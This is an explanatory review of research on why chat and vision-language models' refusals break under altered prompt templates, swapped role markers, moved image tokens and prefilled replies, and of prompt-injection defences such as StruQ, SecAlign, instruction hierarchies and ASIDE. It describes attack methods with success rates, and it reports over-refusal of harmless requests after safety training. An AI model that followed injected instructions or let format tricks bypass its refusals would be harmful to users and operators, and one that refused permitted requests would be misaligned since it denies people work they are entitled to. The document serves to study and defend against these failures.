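In an earlier explanation of the weakness, Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (June 2024) that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

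Starting a reply with those few words makes even a model with no safety training much less likely to give a harmful response. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its reply with one of five refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and the base models had already learned that from ordinary writing.

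The researchers then compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, over a set of harmful answers, using KL divergence to measure how far apart the two models' probability distributions were. The divergence was much larger in the first few tokens than in later ones. Once a chat model is past those tokens, little stops it from completing a harmful answer. When the researchers supplied the start of one, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the model's predictions most for the first tokens, and six updates raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%.

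Qi and colleagues used recovery examples to train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Each example pairs a harmful request with a reply that starts as a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal, which teaches the model to raise p(refusal | request, start of a harmful answer). Ordinary safety data contain almost no such examples, because people don't naturally write a refusal halfway through complying. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply them either, since a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from. After training on recovery examples, the model differed more from an unaligned one late in harmful answers, and it often resisted common attacks better.

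Format augmentation changes the template, while recovery examples change what comes after it. The two explanations differ in the same way. Leong and colleagues explain where the model's decision to refuse or comply comes from, and Qi and colleagues explain how much of the reply that decision controls. Both can be true of one model, because the model predicts the first word of the reply at the last token of the template. But Qi and colleagues' account doesn't explain why removing the markers would make a refusal phrase less likely.

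*SafeSteer* adds some evidence that refusal occupies a small part of a model's output. Li and colleagues compared each token's probability in the steered model with its probability in the original, and counted how often each token was among those whose probability rose most at each position in the steered model's refusals. They kept the 50 tokens with the highest counts and trained the original model on 100 harmful requests, adjusting only the probabilities of those 50. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average ASR over seven benchmarks fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, while the average score for general ability went from 68.90 to 69.17. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ASR barely changed, from 3.75% to 3.54%. The count includes any token that steering makes more likely, so a token can be selected because it is part of the usual style or layout of a refusal. The selected tokens are also in the reply rather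 than among the prompt's markers, so the result fits Qi and colleagues' account more directly than it fits template anchoring.

### How well anchoring fits the behaviour

Leong and colleagues kept the canonical template in place in all their experiments and changed its contents, so extending their results to missing or foreign markers is an inference.

The inference fits Llama-3 well. Without markers, there are no closing tokens where the model can form a judgement. ChatML and Vicuna's template put other tokens in the same place, and Llama-3 refused about as well with them as in its own format. A small case study by Leong and colleagues suggests how this could happen. When a request to Gemma-2-2B ended in a quotation mark, information about harm also passed through that mark, so the model could apparently use nearby punctuation as an extra template token. However, the case study covered only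 one pair of prompts. Vicuna also behaved quite differently from Llama-3, giving about as many harmful responses in ChatML as with no markers.

Budathoki and colleagues' deletion tests are harder to reconcile with anchoring. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave more harmful responses when only the role markers were missing than when the whole template was missing. If the model's judgement is stored in the closing tokens, keeping some of them should have led to fewer harmful responses than keeping none. Broken output may explain part of this result, since garbled responses to prompts without a template count as harmless.

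A simpler explanation also fits much of the evidence. Refusing is something an assistant does, and without markers the model has little indication that it is writing an assistant's reply rather than continuing a document. It may recognise the harm but not treat the text as a request to answer. Distinguishing this explanation from anchoring would require measuring both recognition and refusal in the same unmarked prompts.

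Leong and colleagues don't claim that every aligned model anchors refusal in its template. They also didn't compare models trained with one template to matched models trained with several, an experiment that could show whether the fixed format causes the anchoring.

### What each explanation predicts for format augmentation

If refusal depends on the template, varying the markers after the request should matter most. Changing only the opening markers should do little, because the model processes them before the request. Changing the closing markers should help, but perhaps not in held-out formats. A model trained on five layouts could learn to tie refusal to each layout's markers separately, and its loss would be as low as that of a model that bases refusal on the request itself. With many varied layouts, one general method is probably easier to learn than a separate one for each layout,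 so adding variety should extend the benefit to more held-out formats.

Unmarked prompts should be especially useful in training because the model must judge the request by the time it ends. Their benefit may be limited, though. In Jiang and colleagues' 5-epoch run, Vicuna learned to refuse unmarked prompts but still often complied with prompts in ChatML.

If safety training affects only the first few words of the reply, format augmentation with ordinary refusals teaches the model to begin with the same words after more kinds of prompt, which should help in the formats used for training. The account gives no firm prediction for held-out formats, because it doesn't explain how the prompt leads to the first word. If the account is right, augmentation will fail in any format, whether or not it appeared in training, where the reply begins with words the model didn't choose.

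Recovery examples could lead a model to stop once its own reply has become recognisably harmful, though they don't make it refuse at once in an unfamiliar format. The harmful text comes after the template, so training on recovery examples in the canonical template alone might reduce harm in formats the model has never seen. An attack success rate measured only from the opening words would miss this improvement, since the reply would still begin by complying.

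Researchers could also repeat the patching experiment before and after format augmentation, using the canonical template both times. If augmentation makes refusal depend on the request itself, replacing the values at the template tokens should have much less effect afterwards. If the effect is just as large but ASR has fallen in every training format, the model has probably only learned more anchors, and a new format could still bypass its refusals.

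## Varying the format of harmful and harmless prompts together, 2025

Developers can put harmless requests, with ordinary answers, into the same layouts as harmful ones so that a model doesn't learn to refuse anything in an unusual layout. Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, did this with three vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They released the study in April 2025 and published a later version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

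### Eight formats for the same request

The researchers found the problem while generating synthetic conversations. Some methods for producing training data end the prompt with the marker for a user's turn, so the model writes the user's next message. When the researchers did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starting from a question about cheating on taxes, the simulated user became manipulative and insulting while the simulated assistant kept refusing. They concluded that safety training had mostly shaped the assistant's turns and had left the user's turns largely unaligned.

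Their test formats combine two changes. One swaps the roles: the request appears under the assistant's marker and the prompt ends with the user's marker, so the model replies in the user's turn. The other moves the image. In a vision-language model, a placeholder token shows where the image enters the sequence, and Phi-3.5-vision, for example, expects it at the start of the user's turn. The researchers tried four options:

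- no image;
- the image in its usual place;
- the image after the request, just before the marker for the reply;
- the image after that marker, at the start of the reply.

Four image options and two role orders make eight formats. The wording of the request never changes.

Two of the eight formats are normal ways to use these models. Both keep the default role order, one with no image and the other with the image in its usual place. The other six are altered, but none deletes or misspells a marker or borrows another model's template. The study therefore covers swapped roles and moved message parts, but not the missing and foreign templates that Jiang and colleagues tested.

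### A loss with two halves

Let H be the harmful prompts, B the harmless ones and F the eight formats. The training loss in Shayegani and colleagues' paper, in the notation used earlier, is

L = Σ over x in H, T in F of −log p(refusal | T(x)) + Σ over x in B, T in F of −log p(answer | T(x))

The first half is ordinary format augmentation. The second half asks for a normal answer to each harmless prompt in the same eight formats.

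If the training data contained harmful prompts in all eight formats but harmless prompts only in the two normal ones, a model could fit all of it with the rule "refuse if the format is odd, and otherwise look at the request". That rule is probably easier to learn than recognising harm in every format, because one misplaced token is enough to identify an odd format. The second half of the loss penalises the rule, which gives the wrong reply to every harmless prompt in the other six formats. If the model gives a normal answer a probability of only 1% in those formats, each such example adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 90%.

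The same point holds for any rule based on format alone. Almost exactly half the prompts are harmful, and every format includes both harmful and harmless prompts, so the format gives no information about whether to refuse. A model that used only the format could do no better than choose at random between refusing and answering, with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per decision. To get a lower loss, it has to use something in the request.

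The harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, though, so the model might separate them about as well by topic or phrasing as by the harm in the request. It could also still learn to recognise harm separately in each format, as with any format augmentation.

As a side effect, harmless examples in the swapped formats also teach the model to answer as the assistant where the template has a user's message. The role markers therefore become a weaker signal of whose turn it is.

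Shayegani and colleagues didn't train a version without the harmless half, so we can't tell from their results how much it contributed. The closest comparison uses text-only models and varies the framing of requests instead of the template. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the harmful prompts that each model found hardest to refuse. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%. But the refusal rate on harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%.

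The researchers then mixed in equal numbers of harmless prompts with the same suspicious look. Refusal of such prompts fell to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller one, while the ASR rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. The shortcut is evidently a real danger. Harmless examples reduce it, but here they didn't remove it, since both models still refused far more harmless prompts than before training.

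### The training run

Shayegani and colleagues took 4,994 harmful instructions from an existing adversarial training set and 5,000 random harmless ones from Alpaca. They used 80% of these prompts (7,995) for training and 20% (1,999) for validation. They paired each prompt with a random harmful or harmless image, so the image did not indicate the right reply. The image pool excluded the two test images.

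The three models were Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Phi-3.5-vision-instruct. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on the language part of each model, with the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits, and left the components that process images unchanged. They trained for only one epoch because longer training had led to overfitting in preliminary runs. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, trained for 20 epochs on one fixed refusal.

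The paper doesn't make clear whether each prompt appeared in all eight formats or only one. The loss sums over all eight formats for every prompt, which would turn the 7,995 training prompts into 63,960 strings and take about 2,000 updates at the batch size of 32. But the paper lists the combined dataset as 9,994 samples and doesn't explain how formats were assigned. If each prompt had one random format, training would have taken about 250 updates, with roughly 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per format.

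Whether each request appears in all eight formats or only one matters to anyone who wants to copy the method. Using all eight repeatedly shows the model the same request getting the same kind of reply despite the changes around it. The model has to learn this across different requests if each appears in only one format, but success would then be more impressive and take about an eighth as much training.

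### Attack success before and after

The researchers tested the models on the 520 AdvBench requests and 200 from HarmBench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench before and after training, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Image | Roles | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Default | 0.77% → 0% | 26.73% → 4.23% | 5.77% → 6.92% |
| None | Swapped | 7.50% → 0% | 66.35% → 1.92% | 61.35% → 5.38% |
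| Usual place | Default | 6.15% → 0% | 59.04% → 5.19% | 1.35% → 3.46% |
| Usual place | Swapped | 25.96% → 0% | 69.23% → 5.58% | 55.58% → 3.08% |
| After the request | Default | 7.69% → 0% | 85.00% → 3.27% | 3.65% → 3.27% |
| After the request | Swapped | 30.00% → 0% | 46.73% → 6.35% | 61.92% → 3.27% |
| Start of the reply | Default | 31.73% → 0% | 66.73% → 5.38% | 50.96% → 1.92% |
| Start of the reply | Swapped | 32.01% → 0% | 71.73% → 6.54% | 58.27% → 3.65% |

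Before training, the three models had different weaknesses. Swapping the roles alone defeated Phi's refusals most of the time. Qwen stayed fairly safe with either a role swap or an image after the request, but not with both. LLaVA was already unsafe with an image in its usual place.

Phi's results for the two moved images fit the idea that the decision to refuse forms in the last tokens of the prompt. An image just before the assistant's marker hardly affected its refusals, but an image just after the marker raised the ASR to about 51%. There, the model has to start its reply from an image token instead of the marker it was trained to start from. Qwen showed a smaller rise of the same kind, but LLaVA did not.

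The researchers conclude that the user role is less aligned and that combined changes consistently do more damage than single ones. Both conclusions hold in most cases, but their data includes clear exceptions. On HarmBench without an image, swapping the roles reduced Qwen's ASR from 17% to 4%. According to the judge's scores for LLaVA on AdvBench, swapping the roles and placing the image after the request did less damage together than either change did alone.

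After training, the ASR was low everywhere. The researchers' main figures average the phrase-matching and judge scores over seven formats, all except the default format without an image. On AdvBench the average fell from 21.25% to 0% for Qwen, from 75.04% to 2.60% for LLaVA and from 47.38% to 2.31% for Phi. On HarmBench it fell from 31.64% to 0% for Qwen, from 74.07% to 5.89% for LLaVA and from 49.79% to 5.36% for Phi. These figures come from tests with a picture of firearms, and a picture of flowers gave similar averages.

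These averages include the ordinary, unaltered image format, and phrase matching shows a larger improvement than the judge does. The improvement is still very large in the judge's AdvBench scores averaged over only the six altered formats, which fall from 22.5% to 0% for Qwen, from 67.6% to 4.8% for LLaVA and from 48.6% to 3.4% for Phi.

In earlier tests, phrase matching mostly overcounted harm, as it did with the repetition loops in *ASCII Attack*. After this training it may also undercount harm, because the model has learned to produce the phrases that the method counts as refusals. In the default format without an image, all 520 of retrained LLaVA's replies contained a stock refusal phrase, yet the judge classified 22 of them as harmful. The paper doesn't report whether the judge was wrong about those 22 or the model refused and then helped anyway.

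Shayegani and colleagues write that training reduced the ASR in all eight formats for all three models, but the judge's scores don't show this for Phi. In Phi's default text format, the rate on AdvBench rose from 5.77% to 6.92% (from 30 requests to 36), which could easily be noise, and the rate on HarmBench fell from 20.5% to 13.5%. The results in the ordinary image format are a little more worrying. The rate rose from 1.35% to 3.46% on AdvBench and from 2% to 6% on HarmBench, and it also rose on both sets with the flower picture. These rates are still low, but most people would use a vision-language model in this format.

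The researchers checked that none of the harmless test prompts appeared in the training set. They don't mention a similar check for the harmful ones, so some of the AdvBench requests may closely resemble training prompts.

### The shift along the refusal direction

To explain why the altered formats work, Shayegani and colleagues measured how far each one moves a harmful request along the refusal direction r. They computed r from 500 AdvBench and 500 Alpaca prompts, at the last token of the prompt. For each altered format they then took the requests that had got past the model's refusals and averaged the change in activation relative to the default text format. Call that average change a. Its projection coefficient is

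c = a · (−r) / ‖r‖²

A coefficient of 0 means the request has not moved along the direction, and a coefficient of 1 means it has moved the full distance from the harmful average to the harmless average.

In the earlier example, r = (4, 1) and the format moved activations by a = (−3, 1). The dot product of a with −r is 12 − 1 = 11, and ‖r‖² is 17, so c is about 0.65. The cosine similarity, which measures only the angle between a and −r, is about 0.84. A format that moved activations twice as far in the same direction would have the same cosine similarity, but c would be about 1.29.

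All the altered formats moved requests roughly towards the harmless average. Combining two changes didn't always bring the angle closer, but it did move the requests further. For Qwen, swapping the roles and putting the image after the request gave a coefficient close to 1 in the middle layers, well above that of either change alone. A lower coefficient also explained an exception, a known jailbreak that worked less well on Qwen with swapped roles than without.

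This describes the successful cases well, but it doesn't establish the cause. The researchers averaged only over requests that got past refusal and measured harmless prompts only in the default format. A role swap also changes the marker at the end of the prompt, where they took the measurement, so some of the movement may be unrelated to harm.

With swapped roles and the image at the start of the reply, untrained Phi refused 15.38% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.92% in its default text format. For Qwen, the figures were 10.96% and 3.46%. This suggests that the formats didn't simply make every request look safe, which should have lowered refusals of harmless prompts. The models may have become worse at telling harmful and harmless requests apart. But part of the rise probably comes from the irrelevant image, since an image in its usual place alone raised Phi's figure to 7.50%.

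The main analysis covers only the models before retraining. Measuring harmful and harmless prompts in all eight formats afterwards would show whether training had undone the shift or taught the models to refuse despite it.

### Whether the models stayed useful

The researchers measured refusals on 520 harmless Alpaca prompts and accuracy on VQA-V2, a set of questions about pictures. The averages in this table are calculated from their results for each of the six altered formats.

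| Model | Harmless refusals, default text | Harmless refusals, six altered formats | VQA-V2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 3.46% → 2.12% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 81.53 → 81.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.92% → 5.00% | 2.1% → 5.5% | 67.88 → 63.07 |
| Phi-3.5 | 1.92% → 5.96% | 10.5% → 8.0% | 62.88 → 71.92 |

The middle column is the most valuable result in the study. A model that had learned the shortcut of refusing anything in an odd format would refuse nearly all these prompts, and none of the three models came close to doing so. Retrained LLaVA refused harmless prompts about equally often in default and altered formats, while still refusing most harmful prompts in both. Jiang and colleagues' results couldn't rule out this shortcut for Vicuna, but these results do rule it out, at least for plainly harmless requests in the eight training formats.

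After the training, LLaVA's refusals of harmless prompts in the default text format rose from 10 in 520 to 26, and Phi's rose from 10 to 31. Across three models and eight formats, refusal rates fell in 12 cases and rose in 12, including all eight for LLaVA, although Shayegani and colleagues say they fell in most cases. Only Qwen improved on both harmful and harmless prompts in its default formats.

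An increase of three or four points on Alpaca prompts may understate over-refusal, because these prompts are everyday requests from the same source as the harmless half of the training data. Harmless requests that sound or look dangerous are a harder test. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used MOSSBench, an over-refusal benchmark for vision-language models, before and after a different kind of safety fine-tuning. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. The paper describes this increase as modest, and cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on another safety dataset raised the figure for one Qwen model from 21% to 95%. Shayegani and colleagues' main results don't include a test on harmless requests that seem dangerous.

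The VQA-V2 results are hard to interpret. The researchers call LLaVA's loss minimal, though it is almost five points. Phi's nine-point gain is stranger, because nothing in the training data should have improved its understanding of images. Each training prompt came with a random image, which if anything would teach the models to ignore images. Perhaps Phi learned to give shorter answers, in a form that the scoring method counts as correct more often. If a change of style can add nine points, LLaVA's loss may not reflect a loss of ability, and Qwen's flat score may not mean that its abilities stayed the same.

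A second score, a reward model's rating of answer quality, moved slightly in the same direction as accuracy for LLaVA and Phi. It fell from −11.50 to −11.81 for LLaVA and rose from −9.75 to −9.13 for Phi.

The main results also include no text benchmark for following instructions, such as the MT-Bench scores in Jiang and colleagues' study. The only evidence that the models answer ordinary text questions as well as before is how often they refuse, which does not measure the quality of their answers. The researchers report one training run per model, so it is also unclear how much these scores would vary between runs.

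### Formats the models had not seen

The April 2025 tests used the same eight formats as the training. The low ASRs therefore show that a model can learn to refuse harmful prompts in eight formats at once while still answering harmless ones. They don't support the researchers' conclusion that the model now judges every request by its content. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, another ICLR 2026 paper, notes that models trained against known jailbreaks often fail on newly developed ones, and models trained on known formats could easily fail on new formats too.

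Shayegani and Shahariar's (2026) conference slides for *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* present the same eight formats and no held-out test. Papernotes' summary of the paper says that the conference version's appendix adds models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and briefly discusses unseen structural changes, but the summary gives no results for them.

The researchers could have made a useful held-out test from the original eight formats. For example, they could have trained Phi on moved images alone and tested it with swapped roles, where its ASR started at 61%. Holding out the format that puts the image after the request would have shown little, because Phi already refused well there. For Qwen, they could train on role swaps and moved images separately, then test on the two combined. Each change did little alone, but together they raised the ASR to 30%, so this test would show whether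 protection against each one carries over to the combination.

The researchers also combined swapped roles with eight known jailbreaks, and by the judge's scores the average success rate on Qwen rose from about 43% to 59%. They report these results only for the models before retraining. Repeating the tests on the retrained models would have tested the new refusals on prompts that differ from the training data in wording as well as format.

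An image in the middle of the request would also be a natural format to test, since the study puts images only before or after it. *Mitigating Vision Text Order Bias in Vision Language Model* (2026) found that the ordinary performance of leading open models peaks when the image is at the start or end of the input and collapses when it is in between. The test would need harmless prompts as well, because a model that can't understand the input might fail to refuse harmful requests for the same reason that it fails to answer harmless ones.

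Testing beyond the training formats becomes more important as models accept more kinds of input. One image with four options gives eight formats. A second input with four options, such as a sound clip, would bring the number to 32, before counting missing or misspelt markers. Shayegani and colleagues point out that the number of arrangements grows combinatorially, so developers can't train on all of them and have to rely on refusal carrying over to the rest. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, treat this as part of a wider failure of safety training to carry over between inputs with the same meaning. They found weaknesses when a request was translated or split across several turns or images.

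For text-only models, paired augmentation of this kind was still mostly a proposal a year later. In April 2026, Shen et al. suggested in *TEMPLATEFUZZ* that varying system messages, role markers and delimiters during training was a promising defence, but left developing and evaluating it to future work.

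## When role markers should matter

Training on swapped roles teaches a model to treat a request the same way whichever role marker it appears under. Researchers who work on prompt injection want nearly the opposite. In a prompt injection, a model follows an instruction contained in text it should only process, such as an email or a web page. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an application that uses a model to score job applicants' résumés. One applicant adds a line telling the model to print 10, and the model prints 10. The line isn't harmful in itself, so refusal training would not stop it. The model has to distinguish text in the résumé from the employer's instructions, and role markers are the usual way to mark the difference.

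### The case for relying on markers

Chen and colleagues compare prompt injection to older security flaws in which commands and data share a channel. Early payphones signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line, so a caller with a toy whistle of the right pitch could make free calls. Applications that pasted users' text into database queries had a similar problem. Engineers fixed both flaws by sending commands and data separately. An application that joins its instructions and a stranger's document into one string has the same flaw.

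*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. It proposes ranking the sources of text so that the model follows the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that recognising where a command came from is a better defence than recognising known attacks. A model that knows a command came from a web page can ignore it however it is worded, but a model that has only memorised known attacks can miss new ones. Memorisation also makes the model suspicious of legitimate requests. If it learns that requests to upload files are dangerous, it will hesitate when the user asks for an upload, putting its own judgement of what is allowed above the user's authority. On this view, roles let developers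 train for goals that would otherwise conflict, such as obeying the user's text while treating a tool's output only as information.

### Reserved delimiters and preference pairs

StruQ combines a filter with a specially trained model. The filter is ordinary software that receives the application's instruction and the untrusted data separately. It deletes anything in the data that could become a delimiter, repeating until nothing changes, then joins the two parts with delimiters made of reserved tokens. These tokens are new to the model, so each one's embedding (its input vector) starts as a copy of the embedding of the ordinary word or symbol it replaces.

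Chen and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on a standard instruction dataset. They left half the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they added a fake reply and a new instruction, set off by fake delimiters, so the data looked like a finished exchange followed by another request. The target was always the answer to the genuine instruction.

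In this research, the attack success rate is the share of injected instructions that the model follows, whether or not they are harmful. Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time on the undefended models and at most 2% of the time with StruQ. Automated attacks, which tailor the injection to each prompt, still succeeded 9% to 58% of the time. The models' win rates on AlpacaEval changed little, from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

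StruQ also passed a test on held-out formats, which most studies of format augmentation lack. The fake delimiters in the test did not appear in training, and StruQ also tested nine near-copies of the model's own delimiters. The most effective of these worked 96% of the time on undefended models and 1% of the time with StruQ. The filter may have helped with some of them, but the model had apparently learned to ignore imitated markers in general.

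In Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), *SecAlign*, an overlapping group changed the training loss. StruQ minimises −log p(y⁺ | x), where x is a prompt with an injection and y⁺ is the answer to the genuine instruction. A model has so many possible replies that making one likelier needn't make the answer to the injected instruction, y⁻, much less likely. SecAlign trains on both answers:

−log σ(β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)])

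Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training lowers the log probability of the wrong answer by 30 and doesn't change that of the right one, the expression inside σ becomes 3 and the loss falls to about 0.05.

The strongest automated attack succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%, with no loss of usefulness on AlpacaEval2.

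The Mistral result is odd if the aim was to make the model rely on role markers. In the researchers' format for that model, only a space separates the instruction from the data, so the model had no clear marker to rely on, yet it still had the lower attack success rate. The injected instruction came at the end of the data in training and in the main tests, so the model could have learned to answer the first instruction and ignore the last. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a later version of the method, places the injection at random positions. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) claims to break fine-tuned defences of this kind with stronger attacks.

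### Training a ranking of roles

StruQ distinguishes only instructions from data, while an instruction hierarchy has several ranks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use OpenAI's current order, which is system, developer, user and tool. They define the rule with sets of acceptable replies. Let B₀ contain every possible reply, and let Cᵢ contain the replies that satisfy the role at rank i. Going down the ranks,

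Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message asks for valid JSON. If the user asks for French, the model should reply with JSON in French, which satisfies both requests. If the user asks for plain prose, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should still write JSON.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks of this kind, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, because a short program can check the result. A second model wrote conflicting messages for the lower-ranked roles, tried them on the model in training and revised them. Reinforcement learning then made the replies that passed the check more likely. Some requests only looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message says is not confidential, and refusing them counted as failure. Like the harmless half of Shayegani and colleagues' training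 data, these requests guard against over-refusal.

Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The score for conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95, but the score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. Science and mathematics scores hardly changed. The model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The researchers call these losses slight, but they are larger than the losses StruQ and SecAlign reported on their own measures.

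Guo and colleagues also tested refusal. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained helpful. The gain depends on the format, because a raw prompt has no system message to hold the policy.

Other recent work varies the training data or adds ranks to the instruction hierarchy. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason, before answering, about how the system and user messages relate. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs each as a Python program, which gives one exact right answer and one exact wrong answer. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on a hierarchy of five ranks and penalises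 serious violations more.

An instruction hierarchy with more ranks may be harder to learn. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), every model's accuracy fell as the number of ranks rose from 6 to 12. The number of conflicts rose too, from none to as many as 11, so the ranks alone may not explain the fall.

### Marking every token

A role marker appears only at the edge of a turn, so in a long document it may be thousands of tokens away from the text it labels. Role embeddings put the information on every token by adding a vector for the token's role to its usual embedding. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) uses four such vectors, one for each rank in its hierarchy, which the model learns during ordinary instruction tuning.

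*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The same word therefore has two embeddings at right angles to each other, one for instructions and one for data. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train. The surrounding software decides which tokens are data.

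The researchers fine-tuned six base models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. They compared ASIDE with segment embeddings and with a standard model that had special delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either part of the prompt. A model scores well if it follows this instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. ASIDE scored between 12.3 and 44.1 points higher than the standard model and was about as useful in most cases. Segment embeddings gave no consistent improvement.

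ASIDE also made prompt injection less successful. On one test, BIPIA-text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another, StruQ-OOD, it fell from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The average over the other four models went from 50.2% to 49.4%. When the researchers gave an injected instruction the embeddings of genuine instructions, a model with ASIDE followed it almost twice as often, so the rotation affects which instructions the model follows.

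Unlike a marker, the role information in these methods is separate from the text, so a user can't imitate it by typing. A damaged template wouldn't remove it either, provided the software still tracks where each piece of text came from.

### Whether models learn roles or shortcuts

A model that resists prompt injection may not be using the role markers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy. They then told it to ignore its restrictions, in either the user's message or the system message. An instruction in the system message should carry more weight, because the system set the restrictions. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the instruction came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system, compared with 100% and 74% before fine-tuning. The model had apparently learned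 to react to the wording of the instruction and become less sensitive to its source.

To separate these two explanations, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data that contained no attacks. In each of about 2,300 examples, the system message gave a task, and the user's message could be read either as an instruction or as data for that task. For example, the task might be to classify the answer to a question as a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message might be "What if humans could live forever?" The right response is "Hypothetical". They then tested the model on real attacks, which it could not have memorised from this training.

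The fine-tuned model resisted many attacks, but it sometimes followed a user's instruction to check grammar, a task similar to those in its training data. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies hardly changed, because the type of task partly determined which instructions it followed. They then added training examples with the contents swapped, in which the right response was to follow whatever was now in the system message. The table shows the share of attacks the model resisted, and its last column gives the results for a different remedy, a gap in the position numbers.

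| Attack set | Before fine-tuning | First training set | With swapped contents | First set with a position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

Even the model trained on swapped contents was using another shortcut, giving authority to whatever came first. When the researchers put general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message, its performance on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the main instruction lowered it much less. The extra sentences might have changed the meaning of the prompt, so the researchers also tried inserting empty tokens, and then changing only each token's position number. Performance still fell as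 the main instruction moved away from the start.

Adding training examples with extra sentences reduced this problem, but Wang and colleagues argue that patching each shortcut will only reveal the next. They prefer to add a gap between the position numbers of the system and user messages. If the last system token is number 8 and the gap is 512, the next token is number 521 instead of 9. As the table shows, the gap helped most on TensorTrust Extraction. Training the delimiters' own embeddings made little difference. On the first training set, swapping the contents worked at least as well as the gap against all four kinds of attack, so the results support changing the data as much as changing the position numbers.

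Ye and colleagues studied how newer models represent roles internally. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's activations. Only the markers differed, so the classifier could learn only their effects. They then applied it to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b. When the conversation was correctly formatted, the classifier assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no markers and 85% with everything marked as the user's text, so the model evidently represented the text as reasoning because of its style.

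Across four models, the classifier still gave text written by users an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text when it was marked as a tool's output. It also rated text as less like a system message the further the text was from the start, even when the researchers inserted system markers. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about position. In 1,000 prompt injection attempts, the success rate rose from 2% for the commands that looked least like user text to 70% for those that looked most like it.

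That relationship doesn't prove that mistaking the role causes the model to obey. A blog post, *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, re-examined the paper's claims and reached no clear conclusion about the cause. Changing how a command is presented may also make it more persuasive for other reasons.

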